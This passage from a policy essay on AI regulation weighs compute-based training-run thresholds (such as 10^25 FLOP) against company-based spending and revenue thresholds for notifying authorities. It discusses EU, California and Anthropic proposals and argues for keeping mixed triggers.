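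Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that by April the Commission still hadn't committed to changing the threshold, even though tens of models were expected to cross it in the following months. The threshold was still 10^25 FLOP in early December.

Raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP would reduce the number of notices, but officials would no longer receive one for a run of, say, 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. This would matter less with quarterly filings, because a large developer would still report the run in them.

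California's procedure is slower. The Department of Technology can only send the legislature yearly recommendations, including on the definition of a large frontier developer, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Anthropic proposes that a federal agency review the criteria at least annually, with safeguards against overbroad discretion.

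Ball and Ramakrishnan expect company thresholds to need revising less often than model thresholds, because the leading companies change more slowly than their models. That seems right, although a fixed sum buys more computing each year as chips improve. Anthropic would adjust its proposed $500 million revenue threshold for inflation, but that would not account for cheaper computing.

### The case for keeping run-based triggers

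A run-based trigger is easier to apply because the developer compares a model's planned compute with one published number. To apply Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample test, the developer would have to decide which salaries, chips and experiments served the aim of building models with reasoning "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition", and two honest accountants could easily reach different totals.

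Duties triggered by a training run also don't apply to companies that train no large models. A company might spend $1.2 billion a year on hundreds of modest general-purpose models, none above 5 × 10^24 FLOP. Under a test based only on spending, it would have to file every quarter even if it planned nothing of interest to the authority. Anthropic's framework would exempt it by also requiring a model above 10^25 FLOP, but a developer close to that figure would still have to calculate its cumulative compute.

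A notification law could use both triggers. Large developers would file every quarter, and other developers would give notice only before a run that took a model past the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider mixed triggers a sensible intermediate step towards purely company-based ones. For notification, there is good reason to keep both permanently, because a small lab planning a single run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP would owe no notice under a purely company-based trigger. If that lab split its run into four, the authority would still need a rule for adding them together.
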